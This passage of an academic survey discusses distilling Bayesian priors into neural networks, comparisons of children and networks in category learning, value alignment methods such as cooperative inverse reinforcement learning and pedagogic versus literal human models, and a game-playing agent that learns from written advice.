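Unlike Kumar and colleagues, who never had to write down the human prior, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) started with an explicit prior and tried to transfer it to a network in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, a bit like the repeated phrases in "under the vase on the table in the library".

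They took their prior from the Bayesian model in *One model for the learning of language*, which builds rules out of basic operations and assigns higher probability to rules that use fewer of them. They then used languages drawn from this prior for meta-learning. In each of 25,000 rounds, they copied an LSTM, trained the copy on some of a language's strings and tested it on other strings from the same language. They used its errors to adjust the original network's connections so that the next copy would learn better. This produced a set of starting connections from which the network can learn a new language.

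McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages held out of the meta-learning. It needed nearly as few examples as the Bayesian model, while the same network with random starting connections needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian model. The meta-trained network was also much faster than the Bayesian model, taking at most two and a half minutes per language rather than between a minute and a week.

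That speed made it possible to train the network on real English, using 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. The network scored 19.67 with the distilled prior and 19.75 without it, so the prior hardly mattered with this much data. It made more difference to a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, which scored 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without. The prior also helped with long chains of phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room", as expected, since it includes an operation for repetition.

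### Whether the network really has that prior

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubt that the network learned to prefer simple rules. They built 5,000 formal languages and varied whether meta-learning favoured simpler or more complex ones. If meta-learning passes on a prior, networks trained mostly on complex languages should generalise worse from a few examples, but they did about as well as the others.

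More surprisingly, a single language could help as much as all 5,000 if it required counting. In one such language, every string has some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. Goodale and colleagues think that meta-learning gives the network a mechanism, such as a counter, that it can reuse for other languages. Their evidence is that meta-learning didn't help GRUs, a similar type of network that can't learn to count in this way. They didn't look inside the LSTMs to check for a counter.

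In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues tested McCoy and Griffiths's network. In the original experiments, when the network had 10 or 100 examples of a new language, it went through them only 6 to 15 times. When Well and colleagues let it go through them 55 times, it fitted the examples more closely but got worse at predicting new strings, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training. A Bayesian learner's prior would normally protect it from this, because the prior makes overcomplicated rules less probable however long the learner spends on the data.

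They also tried the language in which some number of a's comes before the same number of b's. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 a's, the network got a perfect score on McCoy and Griffiths's measure, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it could predict where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 a's, and training on 100,000 examples raised that limit to just 45. The network had done more than memorise, since 38 is more than twice the longest case in training, but it hadn't learned to count reliably. The Bayesian model learned the rule, which works for any number.

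A theoretical argument supports McCoy and Griffiths. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) explains that the method they used is mathematically equivalent to hierarchical Bayesian inference in some settings, with the starting connections as the learned prior. Goodale and colleagues reply that this guarantees only that the network acquires some prior, which may not be the one that generated its training tasks. Starting connections that make a network learn faster are an inductive bias, but the evidence doesn't establish that this bias is a general preference for simple rules.

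Kumar and colleagues' agent does better on human boards, as people do, but it could do so by detecting lines and blocks, without any broader preference for compact descriptions. Comparing performance on two sets of boards can't distinguish these explanations.

### Children and networks with the same objects

An experiment with more conditions can reveal differences that a single score doesn't show. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught made-up categories such as "modis" to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network. Membership depended on an object's size, shape or pattern. The learners saw six pairs of objects, with labels on one, three or all of the pairs, and then had to identify new members. In well-matched sets, a member and a non-member shown together differed only in the feature that defined the category, while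 in poorly matched sets they also differed in other ways.

| Defining feature and set | Children, 1 labelled pair | Children, 6 labelled pairs | Network, 1 labelled pair | Network, 6 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, well matched | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Shape, well matched | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Pattern, well matched | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Size, poorly matched | 56% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
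| Shape, poorly matched | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Pattern, poorly matched | 81% | 82% | 72% | 93% |

Averaged over all 18 conditions, including those with three labelled pairs, the children scored 84% and the network 81%, but the children did worst on size and the network did worst on shape. Children learned shapes from one labelled pair and gained little from more labels, while the network often needed them. Qiu and Leong therefore recommend checking whether a model has the same strengths and weaknesses as people, instead of comparing overall accuracy.

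The comparison still wasn't quite equal. For unlabelled pairs, the network received a signal saying whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while children heard only "Look at these!" Children's scores counted how many of the six members they picked out, while the network's also counted its judgments of non-members. These differences make the averages hard to compare, but they don't easily explain why the two learners had trouble with opposite features. Experience might explain it, since the children had spent years seeing objects and learning their names. Qiu and Leong leave testing networks with prior training to future work.

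Mistakes can be more informative than successes, because many different assumptions lead to the right answer. *From Priors to Predictions* (Do, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and apply it to a new grid. It represented a solver's prior as a graph whose points could stand for single tiles, connected regions or whole colours, and whose connections showed which of these might affect each other. When the graph connected single tiles to their neighbours, a neural network solved 9 of 75 puzzles after seeing two to six examples of each. All nine had local rules, such as shifting or reflecting a shape.

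In a harder puzzle, the rule was to turn regions of fewer than three tiles green. Some people chose which regions to recolour based on colour and ignored size. Do and colleagues found that networks with unsuitable priors can make errors much like people's. But they searched for the graph that best reproduced a given human answer, so a match shows that a prior could have produced the mistake but doesn't establish that the person had that prior.

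People and networks can also agree because of the material they learn. In *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, people and networks learned artificial languages and then named new things. They gave nearly identical names after learning highly structured languages, but not after learning loosely structured ones. When the structure of the data makes one generalisation obvious, learners with different biases can all reach it. A test for human-like bias therefore has to use data that allow more than one generalisation.

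### Larger problems

These methods are hard to extend beyond small artificial tasks. Kumar and colleagues paid participants $1,844 to describe 500 boards of 16 tiles, and covering a realistic environment could be prohibitively expensive. They suggest training an image-and-text model on a small set of human descriptions, then using it to write the rest. The difficulty with programs is that someone has to choose suitable basic commands for each new domain.

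The English experiment comes closest to a realistic test of distillation, and the benefits of distillation there were mostly small. A second critique, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that the simulations don't show rapid learning of English. McCoy and Griffiths also found that distillation worked less well for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, than for LSTMs.

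Large language models can learn from a Bayesian teacher. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained them to imitate Bayesian updating and found that the models acquired a more general ability to reason about probabilities. This teaches a model how to revise its beliefs in light of evidence, which is different from giving it human priors.

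## Inferring a person's goals from demonstrations meant to teach

To learn what someone wants, a machine needs both a good prior and a model of how people act. The usual model, noisy rationality, describes someone who is just doing a task. A person who knows that a machine is watching may try to teach it instead, so the machine has to work out whether the person is teaching or just doing the task.

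### A game with one shared reward function

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) see two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function by watching them and then adopt it as its own. First, a robot that watches a person get coffee every morning will want coffee for itself. Second, the standard method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if the robot weren't there, which rules out useful teaching, such as showing the robot where the spare coffee is or letting it try the machine.

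Their alternative is the assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

- S, the states the world can be in
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take these actions
- θ, a description of what the human wants, which only the human can see
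- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀(s, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and θ, which both players know
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less

On every turn both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward on the first turn. The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but they have a reason to do so because both can receive more reward if the robot knows θ.

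Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to prove that the best way to work alone isn't always the best way to teach. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items first, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to work this way learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, which raises the total by more than 4, to 51.

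Making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Someone working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The example is enough for the proof, but if every θ is equally likely, teaching raises the expected total only from 69 to about 69.3.

The benefit was clearer in a simulation where the human steered the robot around a grid and the robot then had to act alone. In one case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the teacher visited both good areas. Across 500 reward functions, the robot did reliably better after teaching, even though it used a standard algorithm designed to learn from an expert.

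Finding the best joint plan is extremely hard when several players each have private information, because each may have to form beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human knows. A coordinator who sees everything except θ could plan for both players. On each turn, the coordinator would give the robot an action and the human a rule specifying an action for every possible θ. The human would follow the rule for her own θ, and the coordinator would learn about θ from what she does.

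This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for one decision-maker who is uncertain about part of the world. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. This reduction means the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about θ. But POMDPs are still hard to solve, and the argument assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a plan before they start.

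### A robot that expects to be taught

People don't follow a plan that a computer has worked out for them. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, therefore replaced the ideal human with a noisily rational one who takes the robot's beliefs into account:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Here b is the robot's current belief about θ, and Q is the total reward that the pair can expect after these actions if θ is what the human wants. Q depends on b because a robot with accurate beliefs is more helpful. After seeing the human act, the robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

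b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

These two depend on each other, like Shafto and colleagues' equations for teachers and learners, so Fisac and colleagues solve them together, working backwards from the end of the task. This human teaches only as far as it helps get the job done, whereas Shafto's teacher treats being understood as the goal.

They tried the method in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, the human wants soup, which has no spinach in it, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. If she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach, so a robot that expects her to be informative infers soup and helps her finish it. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe sees the same actions but never infers that she wants soup.

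With four possible recipes, the pairs finished the right meal this often:

| How rational the human is | Human ignores the robot's beliefs, robot uses the standard method | Human takes them into account, robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

No real people took part, and the simulated human behaved exactly as the robot assumed. The human and the robot both change between the table's two columns, so the table doesn't show what happens when a robot expects teaching but the human isn't trying to teach.

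Fisac and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty, which is that the equations can have several solutions. If a person has a red and a blue button for telling the robot to fetch a red or a blue object, pressing blue for red works as long as both of them use that code. People tend to settle on the obvious code without discussing it, but both codes solve the equations equally well.

### Doing a task and showing it

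People change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked online participants to move to one of three goals on a grid. Reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, but participants whose bonus depended on a partner learning the goal still chose the path that revealed it sooner in an average of 1.82 out of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for those who were just collecting rewards.

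The second experiment used tiles in three colours, each of which was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and reaching the goal earned points worth two cents each. Sixty people took part, and the researchers dropped two because of missing data. All participants knew which colours were safe. One group only had to score points. The researchers told the other group that someone would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as well as their own.

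People in the first group took efficient routes. The teachers wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles of different colours. They returned to tiles they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Ho and colleagues' model of a teacher, which has the same form as Shafto's, fitted the teachers' paths better than a model of an efficient planner, even when the planner could make more random errors.

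Both groups won about the same number of points, because detours over safe tiles didn't lose any. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much people would teach if teaching lost them points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task, recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' paths than from the other group's. A robot can therefore benefit from teaching even if its algorithm doesn't account for it.

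### When the robot misjudges the person

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. A literal person acts only to achieve the goal, and a literal robot assumes the person is literal. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot, such as Fisac and colleagues', assumes the person is pedagogic.

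In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. It sees someone take the pavement. If the grass is forbidden, this was certain to happen. If the grass is allowed, a literal person picks either route with probability 1/2. A literal robot that began with no opinion therefore believes that the grass is forbidden with probability

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

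A pedagogic person would always walk on permitted grass, to show that it is permitted. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, therefore lowers the likelihood that she would avoid permitted grass from 1/2 to 0. When she avoids the grass, the robot infers with probability 1 that it is forbidden. That certainty is justified if she was teaching, but if she was just walking home, the probability should be only 2/3. The mistake is also hard to undo, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, whatever evidence comes later.

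Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one does less harm than the reverse. The robot assigns the person's goal a probability of 2/3 when it could have been certain, so its inference is too weak but still justified.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. Call the literal human H₀ and the literal robot R₀, the pedagogic human H₁ and the pedagogic robot R₁, and let U be the payoff that each pair achieves. Then

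U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is by definition the robot that does best with H₁, so R₀ can't do better with her.
2. H₁ is by definition at least as good a partner for R₀ as H₀ is, since she has adapted her behaviour to that robot.
3. R₀ is by definition the robot that does best with H₀, so R₁ can't do better with her.

This works as long as the human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would, even if she teaches imperfectly.

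The grass example gives the ranking some numbers. Suppose the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and measure the robot's error as the squared difference between its probability and the truth, where 1 means forbidden and 0 means allowed:

| Walker | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
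| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

A robot that ignored the walker and stayed at 50% would also have an error of 0.25, so the pedagogic robot gains nothing from watching a literal person.

Which robot to build depends on how many people are teaching, so the ranking alone doesn't determine it. In this example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average error only when more than 60% of walkers are teaching.

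### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. Each robot had to pick the right reward function out of eight. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. The safe conclusion is that the pedagogic robot had no advantage even in the situation it was designed for. It did have an advantage with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

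Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people vary. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only trying to score, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. Some of the others may have ignored the instruction or not known how to follow it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

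They acknowledge that this explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real people must also have departed from the model in other, unidentified ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more than the literal one.

Giving the robot a better model of people may not make it more accurate because, as Milli and Dragan point out, a model can be better at predicting behaviour from goals and yet worse at inferring goals from behaviour. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either alone, but a robot that used the mixture was no more accurate at inferring their goals.

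A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can be worse at inferring their goals, as an invented example with nine people shows. Three people have goal A, and six have goal B. Two of those with goal A do something that only people with that goal do, and the third does something ambiguous. Four of those with goal B do something unique to that goal, and the other two do the ambiguous thing. One model gets all these proportions right. Another wrongly predicts that people with goal B do the ambiguous thing two-thirds of the time, instead of one-third. The accurate model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable, but the inaccurate one assigns a higher probability to people's true goals.

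In the example, the robot assumes that both goals are equally common, but B is twice as common in the data. The error in the second model happens to compensate for this wrong prior. With the right prior, the accurate model would do better. So the example shows that improving a human model can backfire when the prior is wrong, which is likely enough in practice, but it doesn't show that accuracy is a bad aim.

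Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, are more optimistic about learners that reason about their teachers. A teacher repeatedly picks the most helpful example from a small batch, and the learner infers what must be true for the teacher to have preferred it to the rest. They prove that under certain assumptions this learner improves faster than one that ignores why the examples were chosen, and they report an advantage with human teachers too. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's findings, because a person whose only job is to choose examples is almost certainly teaching, whereas someone crossing a grid or a lawn may have other things in mind.

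### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

Human models are fragile, but more data alone cannot replace them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without further assumptions, no amount of data lets a machine work out both what people want and how they go wrong.

One way to model a person is to divide them into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. A robot observes only the behaviour. If someone always chooses tea over coffee, she may like tea and choose rationally, or she may hate tea and be anti-rational, always picking what she likes least. Both explanations predict the same choices, but a robot that inferred the second would bring her coffee. The formula for noisy rationality has the same ambiguity, because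 reversing the signs of β and of every value leaves exp(β × value) unchanged. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, which is reasonable, but they didn't learn it from behaviour.

She may also want nothing at all and have a planner that produces tea-drinking whatever the reward function. Or she may be perfectly rational and value doing exactly what she does at each moment, mistakes included. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Acting cautiously doesn't protect a robot either, because whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

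Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that preferring simplicity doesn't help. The anti-rational explanation needs hardly any more code than the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs. The explanation that she wants nothing needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account of a real person is probably longer, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

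The claim about sensible accounts is supported by an argument but not proved, and program length depends on the programming language. But the problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on that claim. In any ordinary programming language, two minus signs add little to a program's length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a more realistic case. Alice has a strong hand at poker, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. We would normally try to tell which by looking at what else she does, such as how she plays when she already knows his hand. This works because we assume she acts sensibly in that easier case. Asking her has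 the same limitation, because her answer is more behaviour that someone has to interpret.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Their conclusion is one of the better arguments for giving machines something like human priors, because more data can't replace those priors here. Designers have to use some model of the human, though they can choose which one.

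### How wrong a human model can be

No model of people will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging result and an encouraging one. The discouraging result is that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering, a hypothetical person can behave almost exactly as the robot assumes and still lead it to infer a very wrong reward function. This case is artificial, because the person has to deviate at precisely the actions the robot happens to see.

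The encouraging result needs a condition on how behaviour changes with rewards. Roughly, if an option has become less attractive to someone as the rewards change in one direction, it can't become more attractive again as they change further. In that case

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 / c) × average error of the human model

where the constant c is larger when behaviour responds to rewards in a more clear-cut way. Halving the error of the human model then halves the limit on the error in the rewards. The condition can fail even in simple navigation problems, but Hong and colleagues found that small errors stayed small with several simulated biases and with real people landing a spacecraft in a video game.

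Larger errors in a robot's model of a person can leave it worse off than if it had learned nothing. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), simulated robots that treated systematically biased people as noisily rational sometimes ended up with less accurate beliefs than they had started with. Robots that assumed the right kind of bias did better, even when they were wrong about its strength.

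With the right model, biased people can even be easier to learn from than rational ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver merging into traffic. A far-sighted driver does the same thing whether or not she likes to go fast. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so only the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals the preference.

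### Learning people's biases

Normative assumptions can be fairly weak, and some researchers have tried to assume just enough for a machine to learn the rest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows why this is needed with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A robot that assumes the student is rational could conclude that they wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. If it instead assumes the wrong bias, a weakness for immediate pleasures, it could conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can do it again.

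Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then searched for the reward function that would make this network reproduce the behaviour. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They needed a second assumption as well, and tried two options. In one version, the robot had the true rewards for some of the tasks. In the other, it had none, but the network started as a copy of an optimal planner, on the assumption that people are not too far from optimal.

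They tested both on twelve simulated people in mazes, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. The scores show how much of the available reward a robot collected when it acted on what it had inferred:

| What the network assumed or learned | Average share of the reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal person | 67.0% |
| Assumed a noisily rational person | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
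| Learned the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Without help, the network predicted people's actions well but inferred the wrong rewards.

Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because neural networks were poor planners. When the simulated person acted optimally, a robot with an exact planning algorithm collected 98.1% of the reward, against about 87% for the learned planners. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support learning more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact algorithm did very badly with some simulated people who made random errors and averaged only 71.9% over all twelve simulated people.

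A later method removes the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on many examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' test, it came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person. It could also learn from behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task. In one simulation, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a destination, but the only demonstrations were gestures towards that destination. The arm still covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% when it trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator got no closer to the goal than where they started.

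Schwarzer and colleagues see this as support for the view that general learners with enough data outperform those with built-in assumptions. The method needs no explicit model of the human, but assumptions about people can still enter through the training data, which must include the true rewards. These are easy to supply in a simulator. With real people, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers would first have to infer what each person wanted, and any mistake they made about people's biases would end up in the data. The behaviour must also come from the same source as in training, so a network trained on people doing their work may not infer their goals correctly once they start to teach.

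Other recent work makes the model of the human more flexible. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, whereas earlier methods assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with people's ratings of language models' answers. It adjusts how rational the rater is assumed to be for each judgement, because discounting every judgement on a tricky question would also discount those of people who weren't misled.

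The robot can also reduce its uncertainty about whether someone is teaching by asking them to teach. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person first demonstrates a task without guidance. The robot then asks for more demonstrations, directing the person's attention to whatever the first ones left unclear. It uses a different β for each batch, on the assumption that people are more careful about something they have just been asked about.

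## Learning video games from written advice and experience

The robot in an assistance game knows how its world works and has to find out what a person wants. Someone starting an unfamiliar video game also has to learn the rules, either by playing or by reading what an earlier player wrote. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that learns in both ways. The agent treats a message as evidence about the game, much as Shafto and colleagues' learners treat a teacher's examples as evidence about a rectangle.

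They used ten games played on a grid of coloured squares. The player controls a dark blue square and has to discover which colours are deadly, which are useful and how to win. In a game called *beesAndBirds*, for example, yellow squares kill the player, who wins by getting rid of the green ones. Each game has four levels.

A typical reinforcement learning agent, such as DQN, the network that struggled with Frostbite, learns from rewards by trial and error. A theory-based reinforcement learning agent instead guesses the rules of the game, checks them against what happens and plans with its best guess. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with an agent that learned 90 games about as efficiently as people do. That agent learned only from its own play, and Colas and colleagues added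 advice as a second source of learning.

### Rules as a small program

The agent's theory of a game is a short program in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). The program gives each colour a type, such as a missile or something the player can push. It also specifies what happens when two colours collide, what earns points, and how the player wins or loses. The agent can run the program to predict what would happen next.

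With T for a theory, E for the agent's experience and L for the message it has read, Bayes' rule becomes

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The prior, P(T), gives higher probability to theories with fewer rules. Any two colours have a 25% chance of affecting each other, and the nine kinds of effect are equally likely, so a particular rule such as "yellow kills the player" starts with a probability of 0.25 / 9, or 2.8%. The probability that yellow does nothing to the player is 75%, 27 times higher.

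To calculate P(E | T), the agent splits its experience into small events, such as a square moving, a reward or a lost life. For each event, it starts the candidate game from the state just before the event, repeats its own action in 20 simulations and counts how often the event happens. It then multiplies these frequencies together. For example, a theory on which yellow squares stand still gives a low P(E | T) once the agent has seen a yellow square move.

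P(L | T) is the probability that someone who believed the theory would write exactly this message. A formula for this would be hard to write by hand, so Colas and colleagues used a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word and can therefore score existing text as well as write new text. The researchers gave the model a plain-English description of the theory and a request for advice to a new player, then calculated how probable the actual message was as a reply. They call this a speaker model. It relates beliefs to messages, much as the human models in value learning relate goals to actions.

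A complete model of the adviser would also describe how the true rules shaped the adviser's experience and how that experience shaped their beliefs. Colas and colleagues skip both steps by assuming that the adviser's beliefs are the true rules.

### Following one message through the update

One example begins with the advice "avoid jittery squares, they kill you!" Nothing has moved yet, so the agent can't tell which colour the message is about. By the ninth step, it has seen the yellow squares jitter while the red ones stayed still. Only the combination of the message and this observation suggests that the yellow squares are deadly.

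Suppose the language model gives this warning a probability 1,000 times higher if yellow jitters and kills than if it jitters and does nothing. The prior odds were 27 to 1 in favour of the harmless version, so the odds are now 1,000 to 27 in favour of the deadly one. If these are the only two possibilities, the agent should be 97% sure that yellow is deadly, without having touched a yellow square.

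Even a game with five kinds of object has over 10²⁰ possible theories, so the agent keeps just 20 candidates and tries to improve them. About once per second of play, it replaces less probable candidates with copies of more probable ones, then tries changing one rule at a time in each. It always keeps a change that makes a theory more probable, and has a one in ten chance of keeping a change that makes it a tenth as probable. The agent searches 20 times as much when it dies or sees a new kind of object.

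Random changes would rarely produce "yellow kills the player", so the agent also uses the language model to suggest rules. It gives the model the message and multiple-choice questions, such as what happens when dark blue touches yellow, with "I don't know" as one of the options. The agent then averages the model's probabilities with those from its ordinary method. If the ordinary method gives the deadly rule its prior probability of 2.8% and the language model gives it 90%, the agent will suggest that rule 46% of the time when it reconsiders that pair of colours.

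When a standard search of this kind decides whether to keep a change, it corrects for bias in how changes are proposed. The acceptance rule that Colas and colleagues give has no such correction, so advice can count twice, once when the agent picks a rule to try and again when it scores the resulting theory.

The rest of the example message is advice to free the light green squares to clear a way through orange barriers. The advice is useless on the first level, which has no orange or light green. When both colours appear on the second level, the agent searches again with the same message and infers that light green destroys orange.

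### Choosing what to do next

The agent plans with whichever theory is currently most probable. Its possible goals are collisions that it can cause, for example by touching a square or pushing one square into another. A collision is worth 10 if it would help win the game, and less if it would protect something essential, make a tool or collect a reward.

The agent adds a bonus for collisions it could learn from, and the bonus grows with how much its 20 theories differ about the result. If 12 of them predict that nothing will happen and 8 predict that the other square will be destroyed, the bonus is 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. The agent then picks a goal at random, with probability proportional to the goal's total value. The bonus is always below 1, so it matters most when the agent doesn't yet know how to win.

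The agent pursues its goal by simulating sequences of ten actions and repeatedly altering them to find better ones. Reaching the goal adds at most 1 point to a sequence's score, while winning adds 100 and losing subtracts 100. An agent that believes the warning about yellow will therefore take a long detour to avoid it.

### How much advice helped

Colas and colleagues recruited 122 people online and excluded two who failed to complete any level in at least three games. The remaining 120 each played five of the ten games. A third received no advice, a third read a message from an earlier human player, and a third read one from the agent. People could earn a bonus for playing well and another if their own advice helped its reader. The agent played each game 20 times in each condition and received the same messages as the people.

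The instructions gave people 15 lives per game, but the results refer to a budget of 10. Colas and colleagues probably analysed only the first 10 lives, though they don't explain the difference.

Without advice, the median person solved nine of the ten games and the agent solved all ten. People and the agent had trouble with different things. In *relational*, players have to find out which combinations of objects create new ones. A quarter of people tested combinations systematically and did about as well as the agent, but 40% couldn't solve even two of the four levels. In *avoidGeorge*, which requires fast planning to protect allies, the agent completed a median of four levels and people completed none.

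Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. Colas and colleagues also calculated the area under each learning curve, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards completing more levels and completing them sooner. These are the gains over learning from experience alone:

| Learner | Advice from people | Advice from the agent |
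|---|---|---|
| People | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| Agent | +0.04 | +0.088 |

All four gains were statistically significant. The agent's gain from human advice was small on this scale, although it made half as many attempts. It was already learning quickly, so there was less to improve. People did slightly better with the agent's advice than with other people's, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.26).

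In four games, players who had read a warning about a danger died from it 37% to 67% less often. In *relational*, players who had read hints on how to make new objects discovered the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. Advice helped people little in games such as *aliens*, where they mostly needed quick reactions.

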